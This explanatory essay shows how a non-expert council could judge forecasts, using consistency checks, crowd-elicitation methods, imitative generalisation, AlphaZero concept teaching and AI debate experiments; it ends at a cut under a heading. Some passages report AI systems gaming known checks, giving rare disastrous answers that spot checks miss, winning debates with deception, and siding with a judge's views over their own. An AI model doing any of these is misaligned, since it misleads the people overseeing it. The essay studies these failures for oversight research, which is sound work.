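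In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied four checks to two early language models. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 31% | 13% |
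| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The Bayes' rule figures look especially bad partly because the researchers scored that check by the square root of the gap, so a gap of four percentage points was enough to count as a strong violation. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

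An inconsistent source may still have far more expertise than the evaluator. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win. Yet in about one in 1,100 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), so some of its evaluations must have been badly wrong.

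Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They used eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared their inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Inconsistency on the conditional probability check, which the river town's AI system failed, had the strongest correlation with the Brier score, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on this check tended to forecast worse.

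The 0.92 correlation probably overstates the relationship, since it is the highest of ten and comes from a small set of models. Better models also tend to be better across tasks. A model's error rate on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The correlations for all ten consistency checks combined were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

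Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model several related questions and then adjusted its answers to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program used, but not reliably on others, and they were no more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, strong violations of the check on opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of the rewording check rose from 13% to 17%. A developer who knows the checks in advance can therefore prepare a system to pass them.

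Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails the check on conditional probabilities, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A simple model can pass every check. If the engineer calculates his forecasts from a 1% yearly chance of a flood, he will give 10% for ten years, 18% for twenty and 26% for thirty. The consultant, starting from 2%, will give 18%, 33% and 45%. Both sets are consistent, but they can't both be right. Consistency checks therefore can't settle a dispute between two people who have each done the arithmetic properly. They are most useful for sources that judge each question separately, as AI systems and human pundits often do.

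### The surprisingly popular answer

The council could instead ask many hydrologists whether clearing the forest has changed the river. A majority vote would fail if only a few of them had seen the decisive evidence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their own answer and for the share of the others they expect to give each answer. The evaluator then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

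In a well-known example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which is actually Harrisburg. PsyPost explains that almost everyone expected other people to say yes, but far fewer did, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, while those who have never heard of Harrisburg have no reason to expect disagreement.

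To see why this can work for the river, suppose 30% of hydrologists would notice signs of a change if there was one, and 5% would think they noticed signs if there wasn't. All the hydrologists know these two percentages, and they all start out putting 50% on a change. By Bayes' theorem, those who think they noticed signs raise that to 86% and answer yes. The rest lower it to 42% and answer no.

| | If the river has changed | If it hasn't |
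|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 30% | 5% |
| Average prediction of that share | 19% | 16% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Answer of the more confident group | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The majority and the more confident group each give the same answer whether or not the river has changed, so neither helps here. The surprisingly popular answer is right in both cases. The share of people who answer yes is 30% if the river has changed and 5% if it hasn't. Nobody knows which it is, so everyone predicts a share in between. Yes is therefore more common than predicted if the river has changed, and no is more common than predicted if it hasn't.

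MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. The questions had known answers, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for forecasts.

The method fails if people misjudge how opinions spread. Suppose the river hasn't changed, but a levee builder's advertising has persuaded 25% of the hydrologists that it has, and nobody has allowed for this in their predictions. On average, they then predict that about 18% will answer "yes", so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method gives the wrong answer. The council can use the method without knowing which hydrologists are well informed, but it has to assume that an unexpectedly large minority has found evidence rather than just seen the same advertising.

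### Paying for honest answers

Hydrologists might also hide an unpopular view. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, uses the same idea to reward honesty. Each answer earns the logarithm of the share of people who gave it divided by the share people predicted (using a geometric average of the predictions). Respondents earn further points for predicting the shares accurately. In the river example, the points for each answer would be:

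| Answer | If the river has changed | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | −1.16 |
| No | −0.15 | 0.13 |

A hydrologist who has noticed signs of a change puts 86% on the first column. She knows she is in the minority either way, but she expects 0.26 points for saying yes and −0.11 for saying no, so she does best by saying what she thinks. A hydrologist who has noticed nothing expects 0.01 points for saying no and −0.46 for saying yes, so he also does best by answering honestly.

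Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members all agree on how the evidence would be distributed in each case and expect one another to answer honestly. Even then, the scores reward honest answers, whether or not they are accurate. If hydrologists have all learned to treat rivers as unchanging, they can honestly report the same mistake.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how close they come to other forecasters' predictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions whose outcomes they could later check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule applied to the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging for questions that won't resolve in anyone's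 lifetime, although nobody can repeat the comparison on those.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains how people could find the truth by guessing what others will say. If all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

But they also need to have seen the same evidence. Suppose the council pays each hydrologist for coming close to the group's median probability that the river has changed. One hydrologist has noticed signs of a change and believes 86%. She knows that most of the others have noticed nothing and believe 42%, so she can expect to earn more by saying 42%. Reciprocal scoring then hides the minority's knowledge, which the surprisingly popular answer would have revealed. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) describes a related failure. When people wrongly think that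 others hold a certain view and are paid for guessing that view, the result doesn't reflect what the group believes.

The council could reduce the problem by having the hydrologists share their evidence before they forecast. It could also have them predict the conclusion of a panel that will see all the evidence. Neither remedy would correct a mistake shared by the whole field, because a forecaster who spotted it would lose points for saying so.

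### Nearer events that bear on distant ones

The council could also look for something it might observe soon that would change the thirty-year forecast. One candidate is the signpost it chose earlier, that the river peaks sooner after heavy rain than it used to. Suppose the council has an 80% chance of seeing this over the next three years if the clearing changed the river, and a 20% chance if it didn't.

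To one decimal place, the engineer's forecast of a flood in thirty years is 26.0% and the consultant's is 45.5%. If the council thinks them equally likely to be right, its own forecast is about 36%. The effect of the indicator follows in two steps:

1. If the river does peak sooner, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the consultant is right from 50% to 80%. The flood forecast becomes 0.8 × 45.5% + 0.2 × 26.0% = 41.6%, or about 42%.
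2. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 20%, and the forecast becomes 0.2 × 45.5% + 0.8 × 26.0% = 29.9%, or about 30%.

The two results, weighted by their probabilities (here 50% each), must average to today's forecast. In symbols, for a distant event U and an indicator C,

P(U) = P(U | C) P(C) + P(U | not C) P(not C).

This is also one of the ten consistency checks. If an expert gives an event a 36% chance overall, but 50% if the river peaks sooner and 40% if it doesn't, the expert has made a mistake, because the overall chance can't be lower than both conditional ones.

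To compare indicators, the council can calculate how much of its uncertainty each would remove on average. A simple measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. This measure is highest when p is 50%. For the flood, it is 0.230 today and would average 0.226 after the council learned whether the river peaks sooner, so that indicator would remove about 1.5% of the uncertainty. A break in an upstream dam would make a flood almost certain, but if the chance of a break in those three years is only 0.1%, learning whether one happens would remove less than 0.2% on average.

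Although 1.5% is small, the indicator could decide the vote if the levee is worth its price at 42% but not at 30%. Most of the uncertainty about a flood comes from the weather, and no early indicator can remove that.

### Conditional trees

Finding good indicators usually takes domain knowledge. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to get it from experts in interviews of about an hour. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. These events form a "tree" in which each event makes the next more or less likely.

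The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites, based on the share of the uncertainty about extinction that knowing each answer would remove on average. Nine of the 13 would remove more than any of the popular questions. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding badly, would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

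Eight people is a small sample, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The measure also shows only what would change these forecasters' minds. If they are wrong about which events foreshadow a catastrophe, a high-scoring question can still be a poor guide. Anyone can now forecast on four of the indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), but the series runs until 2100, so nobody can yet score the forecasts that link the indicators to extinction.

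Even a good indicator may leave two sides far apart. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, compared with a ratio of only 4 for the council's river indicator.

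### Does short-run accuracy favour one view of the long run?

When two groups disagree about the distant future, an evaluator might believe the one that has predicted the near future better. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a test of this approach. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods ranging from a few years to the rest of the century.

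When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about these risks than the others.

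Comparing superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields doesn't help either, because the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, but their mistakes differed by subject. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. An evaluator who looked only at the AI questions would have preferred the experts, but those questions covered such closely related trends that they were nearly a single test.

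Short-run skill may still be relevant despite the lack of a correlation, because the questions may not separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about long-run risks were 0.3, but three-quarters of the variation in people's scores came from chance. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

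### What the evaluator has to assume

These methods all reduce the evaluator's need for domain knowledge, but each adds its own assumption. They also differ in whether they could expose a false belief that a whole field shares, such as a belief among hydrologists that a river doesn't change.

| Method | What the evaluator has to assume | Could it expose a shared false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Sources that contradict themselves are less accurate | Only if the belief leads to contradictions |
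| Surprisingly popular answer | People understand how the evidence is spread among them | Only if some people have seen through it |
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecasters expect each other to aim for the truth, and share their evidence | No |
| Early indicators | Someone has correctly linked the indicator to the distant event | Yes |
| Short-run accuracy | Skill on near questions carries over to distant ones | Only if the belief also spoils the near forecasts |

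Indicators are the most promising check for the council, because they depend on what the river does and not only on what people say about it. But the 80% and the 20% are claims about hydrology. The council can ask the engineer and the consultant to agree on both figures before anyone takes the measurements. If they agree, the council can use the figures without judging the hydrology, though both experts could have made the same mistake. If they can't agree, it can repeat the calculation with each expert's figures and see whether the difference would change its vote.

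## Can the missing assumptions be taught to the evaluator?

The checks described so far let the council judge a forecast without knowing hydrology. The council could instead try to learn the few hydrological facts the forecast depends on, if someone could identify them and write them down. An AI system trained on the records of thousands of rivers may have learned such facts, but they would be spread across millions of numbers inside it, in a form nobody can read.

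In *Learning the prior*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed a way to extract the missing assumptions. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, developed a simpler version that she called "imitative generalisation". They suggest searching for a statement, z, of the background assumptions a person would need to make good predictions, and then letting people use z to predict. The statement might run to a few pages and include methods for extending trends, facts about how the field works, and estimates of important quantities. For the river town, z might include the claim that a river floods twice as often once its valley has lost most of its forest.

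A good z has to seem plausible to people, and it has to help them predict data whose answers are already known. The search therefore looks for the z that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Here prior(z) is the probability people give z before they see the data. Each x is a past question, such as whether a particular river flooded in a particular year, and y is its known answer. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to y if they took z to be true, and the sum covers all the past questions.

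This is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The probability of z given the data is proportional to prior(z) times the product of all the P(y | x, z), if the answers are independent given z. The winning z is therefore the one people would find most probable if they could read all the data and reason perfectly about it. Nobody has to read it all, because each person judges only one statement or past case at a time. Christiano also lets z express uncertainty, such as by giving a range for how contagious a disease is.

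The full procedure has four steps:

1. People rate the plausibility of many candidate statements, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
2. People read a candidate z and a past question, and estimate the probability of each answer if z is true. A second model learns to predict these estimates.
3. A computer searches for the z with the highest total score, while people keep supplying new judgements about the candidates it is considering.
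4. People use the winning z to answer a random sample of the new questions. A model learns to imitate their answers and then answers the rest.

The models in steps 1, 2 and 4 learn to predict people's judgements, so training doesn't reward them for using knowledge about rivers that a reader of z would lack. Whatever the search learns from the data can affect the forecast only through z. An AI system's ordinary explanation may differ from the process that produced its answer, but here people use z to produce the answers. The method uses prior(z) to audit the premises and the sum to test them against data.

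### Huskies and snow

Barnes explained the idea with photos of dogs. Suppose people want to label photos by breed but don't know what a husky is. In the labelled photos, every husky happens to be standing on snow. An ordinary image classifier might learn to label any photo with a lot of white in the lower half as a husky, and would then fail on a husky standing on grass.

Suppose there are 20 labelled photos, 10 of huskies on snow and 10 of greyhounds on grass. A person who follows a statement assigns 95% probability to the label it implies and 5% to the other. The priors below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

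| Statement z | Prior | Log prior | Log-likelihood of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| A husky is any dog pictured on snow | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −1.0 | −12.5 |
| A husky is a small, short-haired dog | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −30.5 | −35.1 |

All ten huskies contradict the statement about a small, short-haired dog, so the data rule it out. The other two statements fit every photo equally well, but people's sense of what a breed is makes the one about a wolf-like dog 1,000 times as probable as the one about snow. Someone who follows the wolf-like dog statement gives "husky" a probability of 95% for a new photo of a husky on grass, rather than the 5% they would have given it under the snow statement.

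Enough evidence can still outweigh plausibility. If three more photos showed greyhounds on snow and all were labelled "husky", each would favour the snow statement by 19 to 1. Together they would outweigh the 1,000 to 1 against it and make it about seven times as probable as its rival. That would be the right conclusion if whoever labelled the photos had used the word that way.

### The same method on the river

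In the town's dispute, the engineer says that clearing the forest made no difference, while the consultant says it doubled the chance of a flood. Both claims seem plausible, and one town's records are too short to show which is right.

But a general statement about cleared valleys also applies to other rivers. Suppose 25 valleys each had a 1% yearly chance of a flood before they lost their forests. Someone collects 40 years of records from each valley after the clearing and finds 20 floods in these 1,000 river-years. If the floods are independent, this result is about 50 times as likely under the consultant's statement as under the engineer's. A council that initially gave each statement a 50% chance of being right would now give the consultant's 98%.

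The council has now assumed that its own valley resembles the other 25. An AI system trained on all the records might make the same assumption without anyone noticing. If people have to predict from z, it will need to include a claim about which valleys are comparable, and a hydrologist can then read and dispute that claim.

### Can people rate a long list of claims?

The method relies on people to judge how plausible z is, and critics doubt that they can. People often misjudge single claims, which is part of why we do science. If z is long, they must also combine their judgments of many claims. Suppose z contains 1,000 claims and a reader is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if the claims are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false.

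Checking the claims in pairs doesn't show how likely they are to all be true together. For example, the claims that a fair four-sided die will land on "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" each have a 50% chance of being true, and each pair has a 25% chance of being true together, but all three can never be true at once. If we replace the last claim with "1 or 4", the chances for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three are now true together 25% of the time.

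Bad ratings can also fill z with useless facts. A z that listed every past flood would predict the past perfectly but wouldn't help predict future floods. Accurate ratings prevent this. Saying that a certain river flooded in 1987 raises the log-likelihood by 4.6 if people would otherwise have given that flood a 1% chance. But the claim's prior is also 1%, which lowers the log prior by 4.6, so including it doesn't change z's score. If people carelessly rate the claim at 10%, z's score rises by 2.3 for each such flood it lists, and the search will select a long list of floods over an explanation.

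One reply is that the search only needs comparisons. Christiano suggests that people may find it easier to judge how much more plausible one of two statements is than to give either a probability. Barnes argues that there is no better source of priors than people's own judgment, since anyone who trusts a neural network's starting assumptions more than their own can adopt them. Barnes's argument is a good reason to prefer human ratings to whatever the training process favours, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate.

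### Knowledge that doesn't fit into words

People learn to recognise a husky more easily from pictures than from a description, and a hydrologist may similarly recognise a dangerous valley without being able to explain how. If z contains only text, people who use it may predict much worse than the model they are supposed to replace. Christiano accepts that even if the basic method succeeded, it would be "human-level" only in a restrictive sense, because its forecasts wouldn't match those of a person who had spent years practising on the data.

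He therefore suggests letting z grow to the size of a library and having AI systems debate which passages matter for a given question, so that the reader never has to see most of it. Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. If a note said "this part detects pointed ears", a reader could ask whether pointed ears should count towards "husky" without knowing how the part detects them.

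Christiano later became less hopeful about compressing z. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that a z containing everything a network had learned would probably have to look a lot like the network's own weights, which are numbers nobody can read. Getting people to reason with such a z seemed really hard to him, and he thought it might in some sense only restate the original problem.

### Persuasive but false statements

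A search through many statements will also find those that people overrate. Suppose it tries a million false statements, and people wrongly find one in 10,000 plausible. That leaves about 100 plausible but false statements, and testing them against the data removes only those that predict badly. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims affected persuasion more than their accuracy did, so people may well overrate a long and confident z.

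If hydrologists supply the ratings, a false assumption they all share, such as "rivers don't change", will start with a high prior. The method can correct it only if the past data include enough rivers that did change.

The last step can also miss rare failures. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model trained to imitate people could learn to give a disastrous answer very rarely. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions, the model answers 10,000 more, and it gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 on average. The model has a 90% chance of giving none on the 1,000 questions people check, and a 63% chance of giving at least one on the other 10,000. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

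He and Barnes offered the idea as a research proposal. Christiano listed several unsolved engineering problems, chiefly that finding a good z may be much harder than training an ordinary model on the same data. He also thought it very possible that the approach would fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The proposal works only if people can learn what a more capable system knows and apply it to new cases. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

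The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and collected positions in which the pattern guided AlphaZero's choice. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the weaker version rarely chose the same moves as AlphaZero before training and learned from the examples. The first condition removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also dropped 27.1% of the concepts that passed the teaching test because the patterns weren't specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

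Each grandmaster first solved 12 to 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last tests.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
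| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and gain an advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

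The gains are encouraging, but the study is small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would have been eight or more gains about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and accept that the lessons may partly have primed the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that took the second test without the lessons would have helped to settle this, but the study didn't have one. The scores may also miss some understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

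The researchers never described the concepts to the players in words, and they found it difficult to label them without oversimplifying. This supports the worry that a written z would leave things out, but it also suggests that people can learn some of what words can't convey from well-chosen examples. However, the players were among the best in the world. The researchers chose them partly because such players might be just close enough to AlphaZero to learn from it, whereas a town council is much further from a hydrologist.

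Answers were scored against AlphaZero's own choice of move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt. But if a council learned to agree with an AI system about floods, it might only have learned the system's mistakes.

### Judging an explanation by what its readers can predict

*Oversight of automated research via summarisation* describes an experiment closer to the written version of z. A strong language model studied worked examples from an invented language and wrote a short summary of its grammar, within a length limit. A weaker model then used the summary to translate new phrases or to judge whether a given translation was correct. The experimenters judged each summary by how well the weaker model did.

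In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93% accuracy when it translated for itself, but its summaries were far less useful to another language model that read them. A good forecasting record is therefore a poor reason to expect an AI system's explanations to teach anyone to forecast. People might find different summaries helpful than the model did.

The council could run a similar test on people. It could ask an AI system for a page on what makes rivers in the region flood, then choose past cases whose outcomes neither the system nor the readers have seen. Some volunteers would forecast these cases with the page and others without it. The council would compare the groups' Brier scores with each other and with the score from forecasting the historical frequency. A third group could get an equally confident page, written by the same system to defend the opposite assumptions. If readers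 find both pages equally convincing but only one improves their forecasts, the council should trust the scores over its own judgment of which page is plausible. The test would only cover the kinds of river and flood in the sample. If every case came from a valley that still had its forest, a page that was wrong about the effect of clearing forest could pass, just as the snow statement fitted every photo of a husky.

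## Does debate between experts or AI systems help a non-expert judge?

Teaching a town council hydrology takes time, and the council may learn the wrong lesson. It could instead listen to two experts argue. The engineer has little reason to point out that his 1% flood estimate assumes the river hasn't changed, but the consultant will, because she wants to win. With the weak premise exposed, the council only has to settle the narrow point on which the two still disagree, such as whether the river now peaks sooner after rain.

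Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a procedure for supervising AI systems that know more than the people judging them:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
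5. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers train each to win as often as possible.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In most experiments they assign the adviser's answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. They also usually assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, although Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers.

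### How a judge can settle a question too big to check

Suppose the engineer says that 1,024 yearly river records contain ten floods, and the consultant, who has read them all, says this is wrong. The council asks the engineer how many floods are in each half of the records and checks that the two counts add up to ten. If his total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the consultant points to it. They repeat the process with that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single year, and the council only has to look up that year's record.

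Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. They show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes finding the best move in a Go game of limited length. A novice can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out.

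Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues began testing this claim with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and a third, the judge, saw only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. This figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. A council should therefore get each expert's position in writing before the debate begins.

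The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless without evidence that can't be faked. For example, debating how a coin landed doesn't help if the coin stays hidden. The council can't see the river's next thirty years either, so a debate about them has to end at a premise that the council can check now.

A judge doesn't always need to understand the experts' terms. If both experts agree that the river in every "flashy" basin peaks within six hours and that this basin is flashy, the council can conclude that this river peaks within six hours without knowing what "flashy" means. But Irving and colleagues worry that experts often rely on concepts that nobody can break down into steps like these, and that judges may reject a sound argument because they don't already believe its premises.

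### Experiments with a hidden text

Many early experiments used questions about a short story. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people who had limited time with the story. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and longer debates, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the 2023 team explained its better result by pointing out that its judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended.

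Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar link with AI judges. In one run, debating instructions that won more often also tended to produce more accurate verdicts (correlation 0.89). But in another run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two rounds of selection.

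Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested AI judges on questions where no text was hidden from them. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when they answered alone.

When a judge hasn't read a story, an honest debater who has can quote the sentence that settles the question. But a council that doesn't know hydrology may have the entire flood record and still not notice that the 1% figure assumes an unchanging river. A debate can bring out that assumption, but the council also needs some background to judge whether it holds. Experiments in which the judge lacks such background are therefore a better guide to whether debate would help the council.

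### Judges who lack the background

Two recent studies come closer to this situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI debaters and consultants could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

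*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relied on the gap in knowledge between a strong AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, and people who knew little about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. It did not give the debaters any text hidden from the judges. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only lost interest in researching them.

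| Share of human judges who were right | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better than consultancy in every row, though its advantage among the sceptics wasn't statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were. If we read their confidence as a probability, their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy.

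The comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage because the consultant defends a falsehood half the time, and few people would hire an adviser who is wrong that often. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those where the consultant defended a falsehood. If judges reacted in the same way to a better adviser, they would be right as often with consultancy as with debate (70.1%) once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and more often if the adviser was more reliable than that. A council with good evidence that its engineer is usually right may therefore gain little by hiring a second expert to argue against him. Debate is more useful when the council doesn't know how reliable its adviser is.

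On unfamiliar science, the share of people who chose the right answer rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. This may not show that debate helped, because people who start out mostly wrong will also improve if they switch to guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is compatible with guessing between two options. The evidence is firmer when Carro and colleagues add people who judged a debate before discussing it in a group. In this larger pool, 61.3% were right, and the most confident quarter or so were right 75% of the time.

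Groups did best when they voted. A vote weighted by each member's confidence was right in 65.3% of cases after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A council could therefore have its members record their votes and confidence before they talk to each other.

Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the better models had little to learn because they already knew most of the answers, while the small ones couldn't assess the arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly.

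Even these studies tested knowledge of existing facts, not forecasts. A layperson could look up whether the United States banned supersonic flights. But the answer to whether a cleared valley floods more often depends on how rivers work, which a judge may find harder to learn from a few hundred words.

### What the debaters themselves believe

An expert who sincerely defends a false assumption isn't lying, so the disadvantage that liars supposedly have in debate may not apply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate belief from truth with moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four AI models for their views on each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated each other before an AI judge, sometimes arguing for their own view and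 sometimes against it.

The models won more often when they argued for the view they had stated beforehand. But when another AI model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those against the stated view higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. An evaluator who rewards the best-written argument may therefore favour the debater that believes its own case less.

When the models could choose which side to argue, they tended to pick the position the judge seemed likely to share, even when it contradicted their own. If a council lets an AI system choose a side, the council shouldn't reveal its own preference first. Debaters who could read their opponent's latest argument before replying also had a significant advantage. A council can avoid this by collecting both sides' statements before showing either side the other's.

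### A flaw that neither side can find

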